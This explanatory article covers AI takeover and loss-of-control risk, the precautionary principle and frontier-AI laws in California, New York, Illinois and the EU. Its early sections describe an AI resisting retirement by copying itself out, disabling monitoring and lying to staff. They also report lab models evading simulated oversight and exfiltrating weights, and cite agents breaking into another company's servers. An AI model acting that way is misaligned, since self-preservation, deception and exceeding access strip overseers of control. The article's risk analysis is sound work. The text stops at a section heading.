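# Advance planning and precautionary regulation against technological takeover

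## What is a technological takeover, and what would a plan against it be?

A technological takeover is an outcome in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems hold the decisive power over society and people cannot take it back. Novelists and mathematicians have worried about it since the nineteenth century, but legislators took an interest only in the 2020s, as companies began to sell systems that write software and carry out long tasks with little supervision. No takeover has happened, and specialists disagree about whether one ever could. Those who take the danger seriously often propose laws that require people to take precautions and write plans before anything goes wrong, as societies already do for fires and nuclear accidents.

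### Takeover and loss of control

Scientists and officials mostly use a wider term, "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that more than 100 experts advised on, uses it for situations in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible".

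Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, treats loss of control where recovery is extremely costly and loss of control where it is impossible as separate problems. In the first case, people can still regain control, perhaps by cutting off networks, data centres or even electricity, and they need a plan for doing so. In the second, only work done beforehand can help. A takeover is of the second kind, but not every irreversible loss of control is a takeover. A program that nobody could delete from the internet, but on which nothing important depended, would be permanently out of control without ruling anyone.

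Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in a report for the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, compared definitions of loss of control and found no consensus. They propose a scale instead. A "deviation" does some harm but is fairly easy to contain, a "bounded" loss of control does great damage and is hard but possible to contain, and a "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as human extinction.

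The breadth of the term matters once it enters a statute. Under a bill that US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in 2025, a system seems to qualify if it departs from its designers' rules, which ordinary chatbots already do. Stix and colleagues fear that loose usage will produce false alarms and then general disbelief. But a very strict definition could prevent an authority from acting until control has been lost for good, when it is too late to intervene.

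### Sudden and gradual forms

In a sudden takeover, a system acts against its operators. Suppose a company decides to retire a model that manages its servers. Before the retirement date, the model copies itself to computers the company does not own and disables the software that monitors it. It gives false answers when staff ask what happened, and by the time they work out the truth, nobody knows how many copies are running.

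Researchers have seen parts of this in laboratories. Bengio and colleagues describe experiments in which models instructed to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about it. In at least one study, researchers presented a model with what they said were its own code and weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and it copied them to new servers. Bengio and colleagues argue that the full story could happen outside a laboratory only if three conditions hold together: the system can undermine control, it tends to do so, and people have deployed it somewhere that gives it the opportunity, as access to outside computers did for the retired model.

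A gradual takeover requires no rebellion. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that economies and governments serve people tolerably well for two reasons. People influence them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and they also depend on human work, which is easier to overlook. Labour has received about 60% of US national income for over a century. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep its citizens productive and reasonably content. If it relied mainly on taxes on AI companies' profits instead, it would have little incentive to keep citizens represented. Elections might still take place, but people who wanted to reverse the arrangement could no longer threaten a strike or a tax revolt.

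Kulveit and colleagues argue that noticing a gradual loss of human control may not be enough to stop it, because each institution that might correct the others is under the same pressure. Firms that keep humans in charge lose business to firms that do not, and the winners spend part of their gains on influencing policy and public opinion. They also concede that "no one has a concrete plausible plan for stopping gradual human disempowerment".

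How fast a takeover happens is separate from whether it is intended, though writers often conflate the two. Gruetzemacher classifies gradual disempowerment as "accidental" loss of control, along with cases that could unfold in minutes, such as many AI systems competing for electricity or financial liquidity faster than any human can intervene. Bengio and colleagues limit their chapter on loss of control to the active kind and discuss over-reliance on AI elsewhere. A law that uses their definition may therefore focus on sudden loss of control and barely address the tax case.

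### Frontier models and the counting of operations

Only very capable systems could bring about a sudden takeover, so lawmakers have looked for a way to identify the few developers who build them. A frontier model is a general AI model at the leading edge. US state laws define it as one whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations, which are basic arithmetic steps such as a multiplication. A machine performing a billion billion operations per second would take a little over three years to perform that many.

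Although the worry is about a model's abilities, counting the operations used to train it is useful, mainly because the total is available early. A developer has to secure the chips and electricity before training starts, and can calculate the total then. It can learn what the model can do only by testing it, and Bengio and colleagues find that such tests have become less reliable because models now often distinguish a test from real use. The count is also relevant to abilities, since more computing power in training still yields more capable models.

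However, the proxy is getting weaker. According to the same account, improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, such as letting a model compute for longer before it answers. A model below the threshold could then outperform an older one above it. The threshold is a reasonable way to decide whose work deserves scrutiny, but it doesn't measure well how dangerous a given model is.

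### Three things that people call a plan

Much confusion in this debate comes from the word "plan", which people use for measures that work at different times. A large building, for example, has several such measures against fire. Its fire-resistant walls slow a fire without anyone making a decision. Its inspection rules, which apply during construction and use, set who checks the wiring, how often, and what result keeps the building closed to the public. Its evacuation plan applies once a fire has started, and sets out which staircase each warden should use. These measures cannot replace one another, because thick walls do not show anyone the way out and even the best evacuation plan is of little use if somebody has locked the exits.

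For AI, the counterpart of the walls is precautionary design, meaning safety properties that engineers build into a system before use, such as a shutdown ability that they have shown to work. Stix and colleagues emphasize limiting a system's access. They say developers should grant it only the permissions its task needs and consider what harm each tool would make possible. Developers can take this approach before scientists can explain why models behave as they do. But a system with fewer permissions is less useful, and competitors may grant more.

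A safety framework corresponds to the inspection rules. It is a published document that describes how a developer assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and it governs people's decisions during development, such as whether to train further or hold back a release. It may contain if-then commitments, which are promises to take a specified measure if a specified warning sign or capability appears. According to Bengio and colleagues, twelve companies published or updated such frameworks in 2025, mostly voluntarily, though a few jurisdictions had begun to require some of the practices by law.

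A contingency plan is a written account of who does what if prevention fails. Gruetzemacher complains that research has dealt almost exclusively with prevention, and sets out a sequence borrowed from computer security, in which responders detect the incident, verify it, contain it, remove the threat and then recover.

An off switch can appear in all of these documents. The switch itself is part of the design, the test result that obliges a company to use it belongs in the safety framework, and the name of the person on duty to press it at night belongs in the contingency plan. If a law asks only for "a plan", a company could submit any one of these and leave out the others.

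This scheme doesn't suit the gradual form well, because an evacuation plan needs an alarm. For accidental losses of control, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers, like the halts in trading when a stock market falls too fast. That seems sensible for a runaway interaction between AI systems. In the tax example, it is much harder to say what would trip the breaker, because each year looks much like the one before.

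### From Butler to Joy

People feared that machines would take over long before computers existed. Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) describes a country whose people had destroyed their machines for fear of being ruled by them, so it is an early story about precautionary law as well as takeover. Butler said the book grew out of "Darwin among the Machines", an article he had published under a pseudonym in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863.

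Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), made an engineering argument for Butler's fear. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), he pointed to programs that learned draughts and could beat their own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of practice. His main concern was speed. People steer by feedback, seeing what is happening and correcting it. When a machine acts faster than they can follow, he wrote, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

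Wiener gave the example of a factory owner who programs his bottle-making machines for maximum output. He goes bankrupt under a mountain of unsaleable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. He could have stopped the machines at any time, but he did not know that he needed to. Wiener concluded that anyone who starts a process too fast to interrupt should first be sure that its purpose is the one they really want. His example is an argument for precaution in design and a warning against relying on contingency plans that start only when a person notices a problem.

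Forty years later Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, extended the worry to genetic engineering and nanotechnology. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, held that these fields and robotics share a danger that earlier weapons lacked, because their products can copy themselves, while a bomb explodes only once. Building a nuclear weapon had also required rare materials and closely guarded information, but he expected knowledge alone to be enough to use the new technologies.

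The same essay also describes a gradual takeover. Joy reprinted a passage by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, in which society drifts into such dependence on machines that switching them off would amount to suicide. Kaczynski had gravely injured one of Joy's friends, and Joy thought him criminally insane but still felt that he had to answer the reasoning. Joy also asked the computer designer Danny Hillis about a future in which people merge with robots, and was not comforted when Hillis replied that the changes would come gradually and people would get used to them.

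### How likely is it?

Experts disagree widely about the risk of losing control of AI. Bengio and colleagues report that some regard even human extinction as a plausible result, while others think that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In their February 2026 review, they judged that existing systems showed early signs of these abilities, but at levels too low to cause a loss of control. That judgement is now dated, because it came before the summer of 2026, when AI agents under test at OpenAI broke into another company's servers.

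Stix and colleagues argue that society is very likely to face a loss-of-control threat sooner or later. AI capabilities keep rising, and economic and strategic incentives push people to give AI systems more access in more important places. They expect that some systems will eventually have enough capability and access to do catastrophic damage if something triggers it. Solving alignment, the problem of making a system's goals match human intentions, would remove one trigger, but systems could still malfunction, and nobody can guarantee in advance that they won't. Stix and colleagues give no numerical probability or date, which makes their prediction hard to prove wrong. They also predict only a threat, which good preparation might hold off indefinitely.

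In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026), a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, criticises the gradual scenarios, including that of Kulveit and colleagues. He objects that their feedback loops only ever make matters worse. People in these scenarios see their influence shrink but never organise against it, and he argues that societies have not responded to earlier technologies this way. He borrows the historian Roland's image of an invention as something that opens a door, leaving people to decide whether to walk through. He also thinks that the mere expectation of very powerful AI may cause severe social conflict before any such system exists, much as a rumour of insolvency can ruin a sound bank.

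Jedlička's objection is valid but more limited than it looks. It barely applies to a sudden takeover, and showing that scenario writers have forgotten resistance does not show that resistance would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues had already argued that competition removes those who resist. Which of them is right depends largely on whether people can bind all the competitors at once. Laws are meant to do this, so Jedlička's argument is rather encouraging to legislators.

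The precautionary principle is a family of rules that permit or require action against a serious possible harm before science has established it. It addresses whether a danger this uncertain justifies legal duties at all. Anyone who wants to legislate must then work out what the law should require developers to build, decide and write down in advance. They must also ask which failures a written plan would omit because nobody has foreseen them, and who would have both the knowledge and the power to enforce the requirements.

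## When does uncertainty justify acting before there is proof?

Nobody can prove that AI systems will or won't take over. Governments have had to decide in similar ignorance before, mostly about pollution, and the precautionary principle grew out of those decisions.

### Weak and strong forms

In the 1970s, West German officials based their environmental policy on *Vorsorge*, roughly "foresight" or "taking care in advance". They faced problems such as acid rain and North Sea pollution, where the damage might be permanent before scientists could prove its cause. The idea soon spread to treaties. Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, reports versions of it in at least fourteen international documents and finds that its many definitions are inconsistent.

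The best-known version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. It applies only to "threats of serious or irreversible damage", and it bars governments from citing a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason for postponing cost-effective measures against them. This is a weak form of the principle because it rules out one reason for delay but does not prescribe any particular action. A government that delays for another reason, such as a shortage of money, still complies with it.

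Around 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists wrote the Wingspread Statement at a conference in Wisconsin in 1998. It is stronger because it drops the limits to serious damage and cost-effective measures, and says that whoever proposes an activity should bear the burden of proof. Some campaigners went further. In 2002 Brent Blackwelder, then president of Friends of the Earth, told a US Senate subcommittee that the principle prohibits a risky activity "unless and until scientific evidence shows that the damage will not occur". Almost no medicines and certainly no AI models would meet that standard.

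Sunstein suggests that the severity of a response could depend on the strength of the evidence. Weak evidence of harm might justify only more research, somewhat stronger evidence might justify making companies disclose the risk, and still stronger evidence might justify controls. On this view, a law that makes AI developers publish their safety frameworks needs much less evidence than a law that stops them from training models.

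The philosopher Hans Jonas gave precaution a moral basis in *The Imperative of Responsibility*. He thought that our responsibility now extends to the distant future, and that our inability to predict much about it is itself a reason to have a rule. His rule was to give "greater heed" to the prophecy of doom than to the prophecy of bliss. *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* (Turner and Hartzell, 2004) criticizes him for not saying how much greater.

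Jonas's rule is more defensible as advice about what to do than as advice about what to believe, because anyone who routinely inflates bad news will end up with a distorted picture of the world. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, toxicologists usually set a limit for people by dividing a dose that seems acceptable in animals by 100. They build in this margin because they are uncertain, not because they believe people are 100 times as sensitive as rats, and they can reduce it when they learn more.

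### The burden of proof

According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reversing the burden of proof usually means that a company must meet a fixed standard of evidence before it goes ahead, whereas otherwise its opponents must meet one before they can stop it. This is less drastic than the proof of absolute safety that critics often suppose the company would need. Medicines are already regulated this way. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, gives drug approval as an example. US manufacturers must test a drug extensively before they may sell it, and surveillance continues afterwards because no trial can reveal every effect.

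The best argument for reversing the burden of proof is that it gives companies a reason to look for harm in their products. A company that may sell a product until somebody proves it harmful has a reason not to look. Sachs (2011), in *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics*, defends the strong form of the principle partly because it requires firms to research the risks they create.

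Reversing the burden of proof is harder for AI because there is no agreed standard for meeting it. Drug companies and regulators broadly agree on what a good clinical trial looks like, but nobody has an equivalent for showing that a model will stay under control, and the existing tests are becoming less reliable. If legislators set a high standard, they would in effect ban frontier models, perhaps without meaning to. If they required only what developers can already show, reversing the burden would change little. A compromise in the literature is to share the burden. Those who want to regulate must produce some evidence of serious or irreversible harm, though not proof, and the developer must then supply the information regulators need to judge the risk. This seems more workable for AI, since the companies hold most of the relevant information.

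### Does the strong form forbid everything?

Sunstein objects that the strong form of the precautionary principle "leads in no direction at all". He takes it to require regulation whenever an activity poses a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost high. But regulation and inaction pose such risks too, so a government that applied the rule consistently would have to reject every option. Restricting AI, for instance, may delay new vaccines, and people may die as a result.

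He also suggests why people nevertheless find the principle helpful. They dislike losses more than they like equal gains, so they notice what a new technology might destroy and overlook the benefits they would forgo. They worry about dangers that come easily to mind, and often ignore how improbable those dangers are. Any of this could be true of people who fear an AI takeover, which films have made easy to imagine.

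Sunstein accepts the weak form of the precautionary principle. He calls it a truism, but a useful one against people who demand certainty before they will spend anything. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, Steel gives the name "dilemma objection" to the combined charge that the principle appears to be either trivial or incoherent. Steel thinks most defenders have answered it badly. Some propose ignoring risks below a certain level of evidence, but the evidence for a precaution's side effects may also meet that level. Others say that a precaution is always against a particular danger, so its side effects don't count. On this view, a surgeon who prescribes antibiotics to guard against infection need not consider the spread of resistant bacteria. Steel replies that there is no good reason to leave plausible and serious harm out of the decision.

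Steel's own solution is to adjust three things to one another: how bad the harm must be, how good the evidence must be, and how strong a precaution follows. Two requirements limit the adjustment. *Consistency* means that the version of the principle that justifies a precaution must not also count against it. *Efficiency* means choosing the least costly of the precautions that remain. Both requirements rest on a rule about decision-making as a whole, that it should avoid methods that let scientific uncertainty delay action indefinitely. Steel therefore denies that the weak form is trivial, since regulators do use cost-benefit analyses that cannot start without reliable probabilities, and these would break the rule.

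A precautionary rule for AI is hard to apply consistently. Suppose a government adopts the rule "if there is credible evidence that an activity could permanently end human control, restrict it". If the restriction delayed vaccines, the harm would be serious, but it would not permanently end human control, so the restriction would still be consistent with the rule. But if there is equally credible evidence that stopping careful developers would give a careless foreign rival the lead, and so make a takeover more likely, the same rule counts against the restriction. The government would then have to find another measure, such as an agreement that also covers the rival. Sunstein's objection does not rule out precaution here, but it means that advocates must examine what their own proposals would cause.

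History gives some support to precaution as a corrective to delay. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Steel's review of cases that critics had cited as excessive caution. In many of them, governments had never regulated at all, and in the others the measures were mostly narrow and easy to reverse, such as a warning label on products containing saccharin. Delays in acting on early warnings, as with asbestos, had often led to serious and lasting harm. The record suggests a bias towards delay when an influential party profits now and the harm is distant or uncertain. But it comes mainly from chemicals and pollution, and the limited harm done by unnecessary warning labels is poor evidence that halting the development of frontier models unnecessarily would also do little harm.

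### Imagined catastrophes and realistic ones

The philosopher Neil Manson raised a different problem, which Turner and Hartzell explain and develop. A rule that requires precaution whenever a catastrophe is merely possible can't be used to decide whether to take a precaution, because somebody can always imagine a catastrophe that the precaution would cause. A ban on advanced AI, for example, might prevent people from building the one system that could have stopped a deadly pandemic. Under the rule, that possibility cancels out the possible disaster the ban was meant to prevent. Pascal's argument for believing in God meets a similar objection. He argued that people should believe because disbelief might bring eternal punishment, and the standard reply is that some other god might punish those who believe for selfish reasons.

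Nearly all defenders of the precautionary principle respond by requiring that the threat be realistic. Turner and Hartzell point out that this raises the problem of how much evidence to require. Too weak a standard would still admit Manson's imagined disasters, while too strong a standard would exclude uncertain cases, the only ones for which the principle is needed.

There is no exact threshold for acting, but a known mechanism and observations of its parts help distinguish a realistic danger from a fantasy. By that standard, a sudden loss of control seems realistic enough to deserve some precaution, because researchers have already seen parts of it in laboratories. There is much less evidence for a complete and permanent takeover. The mechanism of a gradual takeover is clear, but critics such as Jedlička dispute that it would proceed without resistance.

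Stephen Gardiner's "core" version of the precautionary principle starts from *maximin*, the rule of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Maximin is much too cautious as a general rule. If one option yields 7 or 6 depending on circumstances, and another yields 15 or 5, maximin selects the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. Gardiner therefore uses it only when people have no reliable probabilities, care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees, and would find the worst outcomes of the other options unacceptable. Those outcomes must also be realistic.

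The condition about gains is the hardest to apply to AI. People can accept it if they think that life is already tolerable and that advanced AI would mainly bring convenience, but not if they expect AI to cure their illness. Steel objects that when Gardiner's conditions hold, almost any sensible rule would give the same answer, so the conditions are little help in hard cases. *There is no core to precaution* goes further, using examples from navigation to argue that no single formula captures what careful people do.

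### Two ways of being wrong

A regulator can err by forbidding a safe system or by permitting a dangerous one. Scientists usually guard more carefully against wrongly reporting a danger, since an incorrect finding misleads later research. Regulators have reason to weigh the two errors differently, because waiting for the standard of proof expected in a scientific journal can leave people exposed to harm, as happened with asbestos.

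Signal detection theory, a statistical method for deciding when an alarm should go off, shows how to balance the two errors. Suppose that a new AI system is worth 10 to society, in whatever units one likes, but that if it is dangerous it will also cause a disaster costing 1,000. Forbidding a safe system loses 10. Permitting a dangerous one loses 990, because society still gets the 10. Let *p* be the chance that the system is dangerous before any tests. The regulator should forbid the system if the test result is more than *K* times as likely to come from a dangerous system as from a safe one, where

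K = ((1 − p) / p) × (10 / 990).

The burden of proof shifts automatically from showing danger to showing safety as the danger becomes more probable. If p is 0.1%, K is about 10, so a ban requires fairly strong evidence of danger. If p is 1%, K is 1, and the regulator should ban the system if the evidence favors danger and allow it if the evidence favors safety. If p is 10%, K is about one eleventh, and the regulator should ban the system unless there is fairly strong evidence that it is safe.

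There are therefore three zones, and their size depends on how good the tests are. If no result is ever more than twice as likely from one kind of system as from the other, the tests can change the decision only when p is between about 0.5% and 2%. The regulator should therefore permit the system at once below that range and forbid it at once above it. If results can be up to 100 times as likely from one kind of system as from the other, the middle zone runs from about 0.01% to 50%, and it makes sense to wait and monitor over nearly all of it.

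The weak precautionary principle corresponds to the forbidding zone, where a regulator acts without waiting for proof of harm. A weak "innovation principle" corresponds to the permitting zone, where a regulator allows a product without waiting for proof of safety. The two principles are compatible because they follow from the same calculation with different numbers. They conflict only when somebody treats one of the losses as infinite and refuses any trade-off.

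This also helps to explain why arguments about AI are so polarised. If people trust no test at all, the middle zone disappears, and small disagreements about p or the size of the losses divide them between wanting a ban and wanting no restrictions. Better tests would give both sides a reason to wait for evidence. Regulators can also limit the losses by allowing a product only a short trial with few users, called a regulatory sandbox. This is practical for a program that reads X-rays, but much less so for a general model whose possible uses nobody can list.

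### What a year's wait is worth

Waiting has a drawback as well as a benefit, and the same example can show both. Suppose the system is worth 10 if its developer builds it now, but 9 if the developer spends a year testing first. The tests would reveal 80% of dangers and never give a false alarm. If they revealed a danger, the developer would give up the project.

Building now is worth 10 − 1,000p on average, and giving up immediately is worth 0. If the developer waits, the tests reveal a danger with probability 0.8p, and the outcome is worth 0. Otherwise society gets the benefit of 9, but with probability 0.2p it also suffers the disaster. Waiting is therefore worth 9 × (1 − 0.8p) − 1,000 × 0.2p = 9 − 207.2p on average.

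Building now is best if p is below about 0.13%, giving up is best if it is above about 4.3%, and waiting is best in between. If p is 1%, building now is worth exactly 0, the same as giving up, while waiting is worth about 6.9. All of that value comes from being able to change course after learning something, which economists call *quasi-option value*. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed in 1974 that reversible choices should be credited with this extra value when people may learn more later and some of the alternatives are irreversible. For example, sparing a rainforest this year has extra value because it can still be felled next year, and felling it can't be undone.

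The result depends heavily on how much the year teaches:

| Share of dangers that the tests reveal | Build now if p is below | Wait if p is between | Give up if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | never | 1% |
| 50% | 0.20% | 0.20% and 1.8% | 1.8% |
| 80% | 0.13% | 0.13% and 4.3% | 4.3% |
| 95% | 0.11% | 0.11% and 15% | 15% |

If people learn nothing during the year, waiting is worth 9 − 1,000p, which is always 1 less than building now, so waiting is a mistake at every level of risk. In this example, tests must reveal slightly more than one danger in ten for waiting ever to be the best choice. A pause without a research programme is therefore hard to justify in these terms, unless people use the time to reduce the danger in another way, such as by preparing to contain it. False alarms matter less than one might expect. Even if the tests wrongly flagged one safe system in ten as dangerous,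 waiting would still be best at risks between about 0.24% and 3.9%.

For a takeover, the main difficulty is that nobody knows p. Under maximin, the developer would give up, because the worst outcome is then 0. Maximin would even rank waiting below building now, because the worst outcome of waiting is a disaster that the tests missed, after a year's delay. It ignores the fact that the tests make that outcome five times less likely. Another rule, *minimax regret*, picks the option with the smallest possible shortfall from what would have been best in hindsight. Under this rule the developer would also give up, because the most it could miss out on is 10. Rules of this kind would forbid the system even if the true danger were one in a billion.

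Regulators need enough evidence to rule out extreme values of p, but they don't need an exact probability. If experts can agree only that p is between 0.01% and 5%, waiting is a sensible choice, because its average result is at most about 1.4 worse than the best option's anywhere in that range. Giving up could be 9.9 worse, and building now could be 40 worse.

They also need a figure for how bad the disaster would be, and people disagree enormously about that figure for extinction. If the loss is 1,000,000 instead of 1,000, the developer should give up as soon as p exceeds about one in 22,000. Much of the argument between those who want to pause AI and those who want to abandon it may be about this figure, which no safety test can settle.

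### The Collingridge dilemma

The calculation assumes that after a year the developer can still withdraw at no cost. David Collingridge questioned this kind of assumption in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, people can easily change it, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, it has become so much a part of the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. His example was an early British royal commission on the motor car, which thought the most serious problem was dust from unsurfaced roads. By the time the real problems became clear, people had already built their towns around cars.

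Testing a model before release mostly avoids the dilemma, because nobody depends on the model yet. The dilemma remains if developers release the model and watch what happens. Once hospitals and tax offices have reorganised their work around it, switching it off will harm people, and those who could order the shutdown know this.

For gradual disempowerment the dilemma is worse, because doing nothing is the irreversible choice. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same pattern for greenhouse gases. Those emitted while governments wait for better evidence stay in the atmosphere for a century or more. Dependence on AI could accumulate in a similar way. Collingridge advised preferring technologies and decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong. That might mean keeping some staff who can do the work without the system, which a competitive firm will see as waste.

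### Permission by default

Some writers would reverse this presumption. The American policy analyst Adam Thierer popularised the phrase "permissionless innovation" for the view that people should be free to try new technologies unless there is a compelling case that serious harm will follow, and that society can deal with problems if they appear. This approach has worked well for many products, and the example above shows why. Suppose the developer could release the system now, notice 80% of dangers during use, and switch it off before the disaster. Releasing it would then be worth 10 − 208p, slightly more than waiting at any value of p.

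Learning from mistakes depends on being able to switch a technology off in time. People can usually do this with faulty software. A takeover is by definition irreversible, so learning from mistakes helps only if smaller mistakes come first and people respond to them. Thierer's rule also has an exception for a compelling case of serious harm, so he and his opponents disagree less about the principle than about how much evidence should be enough.

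The AEI report makes the narrower objection that risk rules derived from the precautionary principle suited older AI, which analysed large data sets for a known purpose, but are a poor fit for generative models such as those behind ChatGPT. It recommends regulating specific applications case by case. This is attractive because a regulator can estimate the risks of a model giving medical advice more easily than the risks of a model in general. But such rules apply only once a model is put to a particular use. When AI agents broke into another company's servers in the summer of 2026, their developer was testing them, and no rule about medical or legal advice would have covered them.

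Ethics Unwrapped, a teaching project at the University of Texas, doubts for other reasons that the precautionary principle helps much with AI. Experts disagree so widely about the facts that it is unclear whether the evidence meets the threshold for using the principle, and using it would not make the balance of risks and benefits any more certain. Ethics Unwrapped still concludes that "better safe than sorry" is reasonable advice when experts talk of an apocalypse. Its doubts are justified if one expects the principle to give a final answer, but they matter less if the principle is used only to decide who must gather evidence and what happens in the meantime.

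### Whose interests does the fear serve?

A more hostile criticism is that talk of remote catastrophe helps the companies that the laws should restrain. Kayser-Bril (2026) argues this in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, written for AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that investigates automated decision-making. He compares AI companies with the cigarette manufacturers who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by calling for more research. He argues that AI executives found a better method, which was to warn that their products might one day end civilisation. In his view, this made present harms such as discrimination and deepfakes look small, and let the executives present themselves as the only people able to control the danger.

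As evidence, Kayser-Bril cites the March 2023 open letter that called for a moratorium on new language models. He says that none of the executives who signed it, including Elon Musk, observed the moratorium. In September of that year, European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen repeated the industry's language about extinction and praised voluntary rules in the same speech. Kayser-Bril adds that before 2023, official documents on AI risk dealt with discrimination and similar problems and did not mention the collapse of society.

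This shows that the companies benefited, but not that they planned to. Kayser-Bril himself thinks opportunism is more likely than a secret agreement. We also can't judge whether the warning is true from the speaker's motive, and researchers with nothing to sell have given the same warning since Wiener. His criticism is stronger as a test of policy. If fear of a takeover leads only to voluntary promises, it has not burdened the companies and may well have displaced laws against harms that are already happening. Binding duties to test models and report accidents are harder to explain as public relations, and some would also help with present harms.

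### Are states already obliged to act?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law obliges every state to take regulatory action now against the risk that AI will cause human extinction, although scientists do not agree on the probability. They base this obligation on the precautionary principle, which they contend has become a general principle of international law, and on states' duty under human rights law to protect the right to life.

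Opponents are most likely to attack the first step in this argument, because lawyers have disagreed for decades about whether the precautionary principle binds all states or only those that have signed a treaty containing it. The European Union's treaties make it a basis for environmental policy. In 2002 the American official John Graham compared the principle to a unicorn, and the United States has often legislated cautiously without accepting any universal principle.

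Druzin and colleagues also rely on general agreement that the risk of extinction is "non-zero". That is too weak on its own, because Manson's imagined catastrophes also have a non-zero probability. The argument also depends on the danger being realistic, which the laboratory evidence supports better for a loss of control than for extinction. Even if a court accepted the whole argument, the state's duty would only be to do something about the risk. A state could try to satisfy that duty with anything from a reporting rule to a ban, so its content would still depend on national legislation.

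## What plans does the law already require of AI developers?

By early December 2026, three US states and the European Union had passed laws that require the largest AI developers to plan against catastrophe. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and Illinois' SB 315 both take effect on 1 January 2027, though some of SB 315's most important duties start a year later. In the EU, duties for the most capable general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. Congress has passed no comparable federal law.

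The state laws are so alike that the law firm Crowell & Moring describes them as a de facto national standard in *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026). The EU's law differs more fundamentally because it requires developers to reduce the danger as well as write about it.

### Who has to write a plan?

The three state laws use the same two categories of developer. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Only large frontier developers must have a safety framework.

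*California SB 53* (2025), as recorded in AGORA, a database of AI legislation, counts fine-tuning and any other training after the original run toward its computing threshold. A company therefore can't stay below the threshold by moving some of its training to a later stage.

The revenue condition spares small firms, but a firm's revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. A start-up with billions from investors but no product yet could train the world's most capable model without being required to have a framework. It would still have to report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but in all three states the penalty clauses for those duties cover only large developers. California's Department of Technology must advise legislators every year, starting by January 2027, on whether to change these definitions.

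EU law covers more companies. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and it sets no revenue condition. A provider may still try to persuade the Commission that its model does not present systemic risks, as the law firm Taylor Wessing explains in *Obligations on GPAI providers*.

The EU's AI Act states developers' duties only briefly. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) turns them into detailed commitments, with a chapter on safety and security. Signing the Code is voluntary, but companies that don't sign must show the Commission that they comply in some other adequate way.

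### The four regimes compared

The Illinois column below follows the engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an official text that predates the one Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026. The law firm Latham & Watkins reports in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* that the signed law has the same penalties and likewise delays some duties until 2028.

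| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU, AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audits from January 2028 | August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 |
| Who needs a framework | Developers above 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Same as California | Signatories of the Code whose models pose systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
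| What it must address | Ten topics, including danger thresholds, safeguards, incidents and internal use | The same ten topics, "in detail" | The same ten topics | How the company assesses systemic risks and keeps them acceptable |
| Must the company follow it? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes for signatories; the Act also requires every covered provider to mitigate the risks |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger to life | "Without undue delay" in the Act; 2 to 15 days in the Code, depending on the harm |
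| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The reporting periods also start at different moments. In California, the 15 days start when the developer discovers the incident. In New York and Illinois, the period starts once the developer knows facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has happened, so a company can't gain time by prolonging its internal investigation.

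For a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum European fine would be $600 million. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, which the company takes in about every 26 minutes. Several violations could add up, and a lawsuit by the state's attorney general would be embarrassing. But if keeping a promise would delay a profitable model by a month, California's fine alone is unlikely to persuade the company to keep it.

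### Where does loss of control come in?

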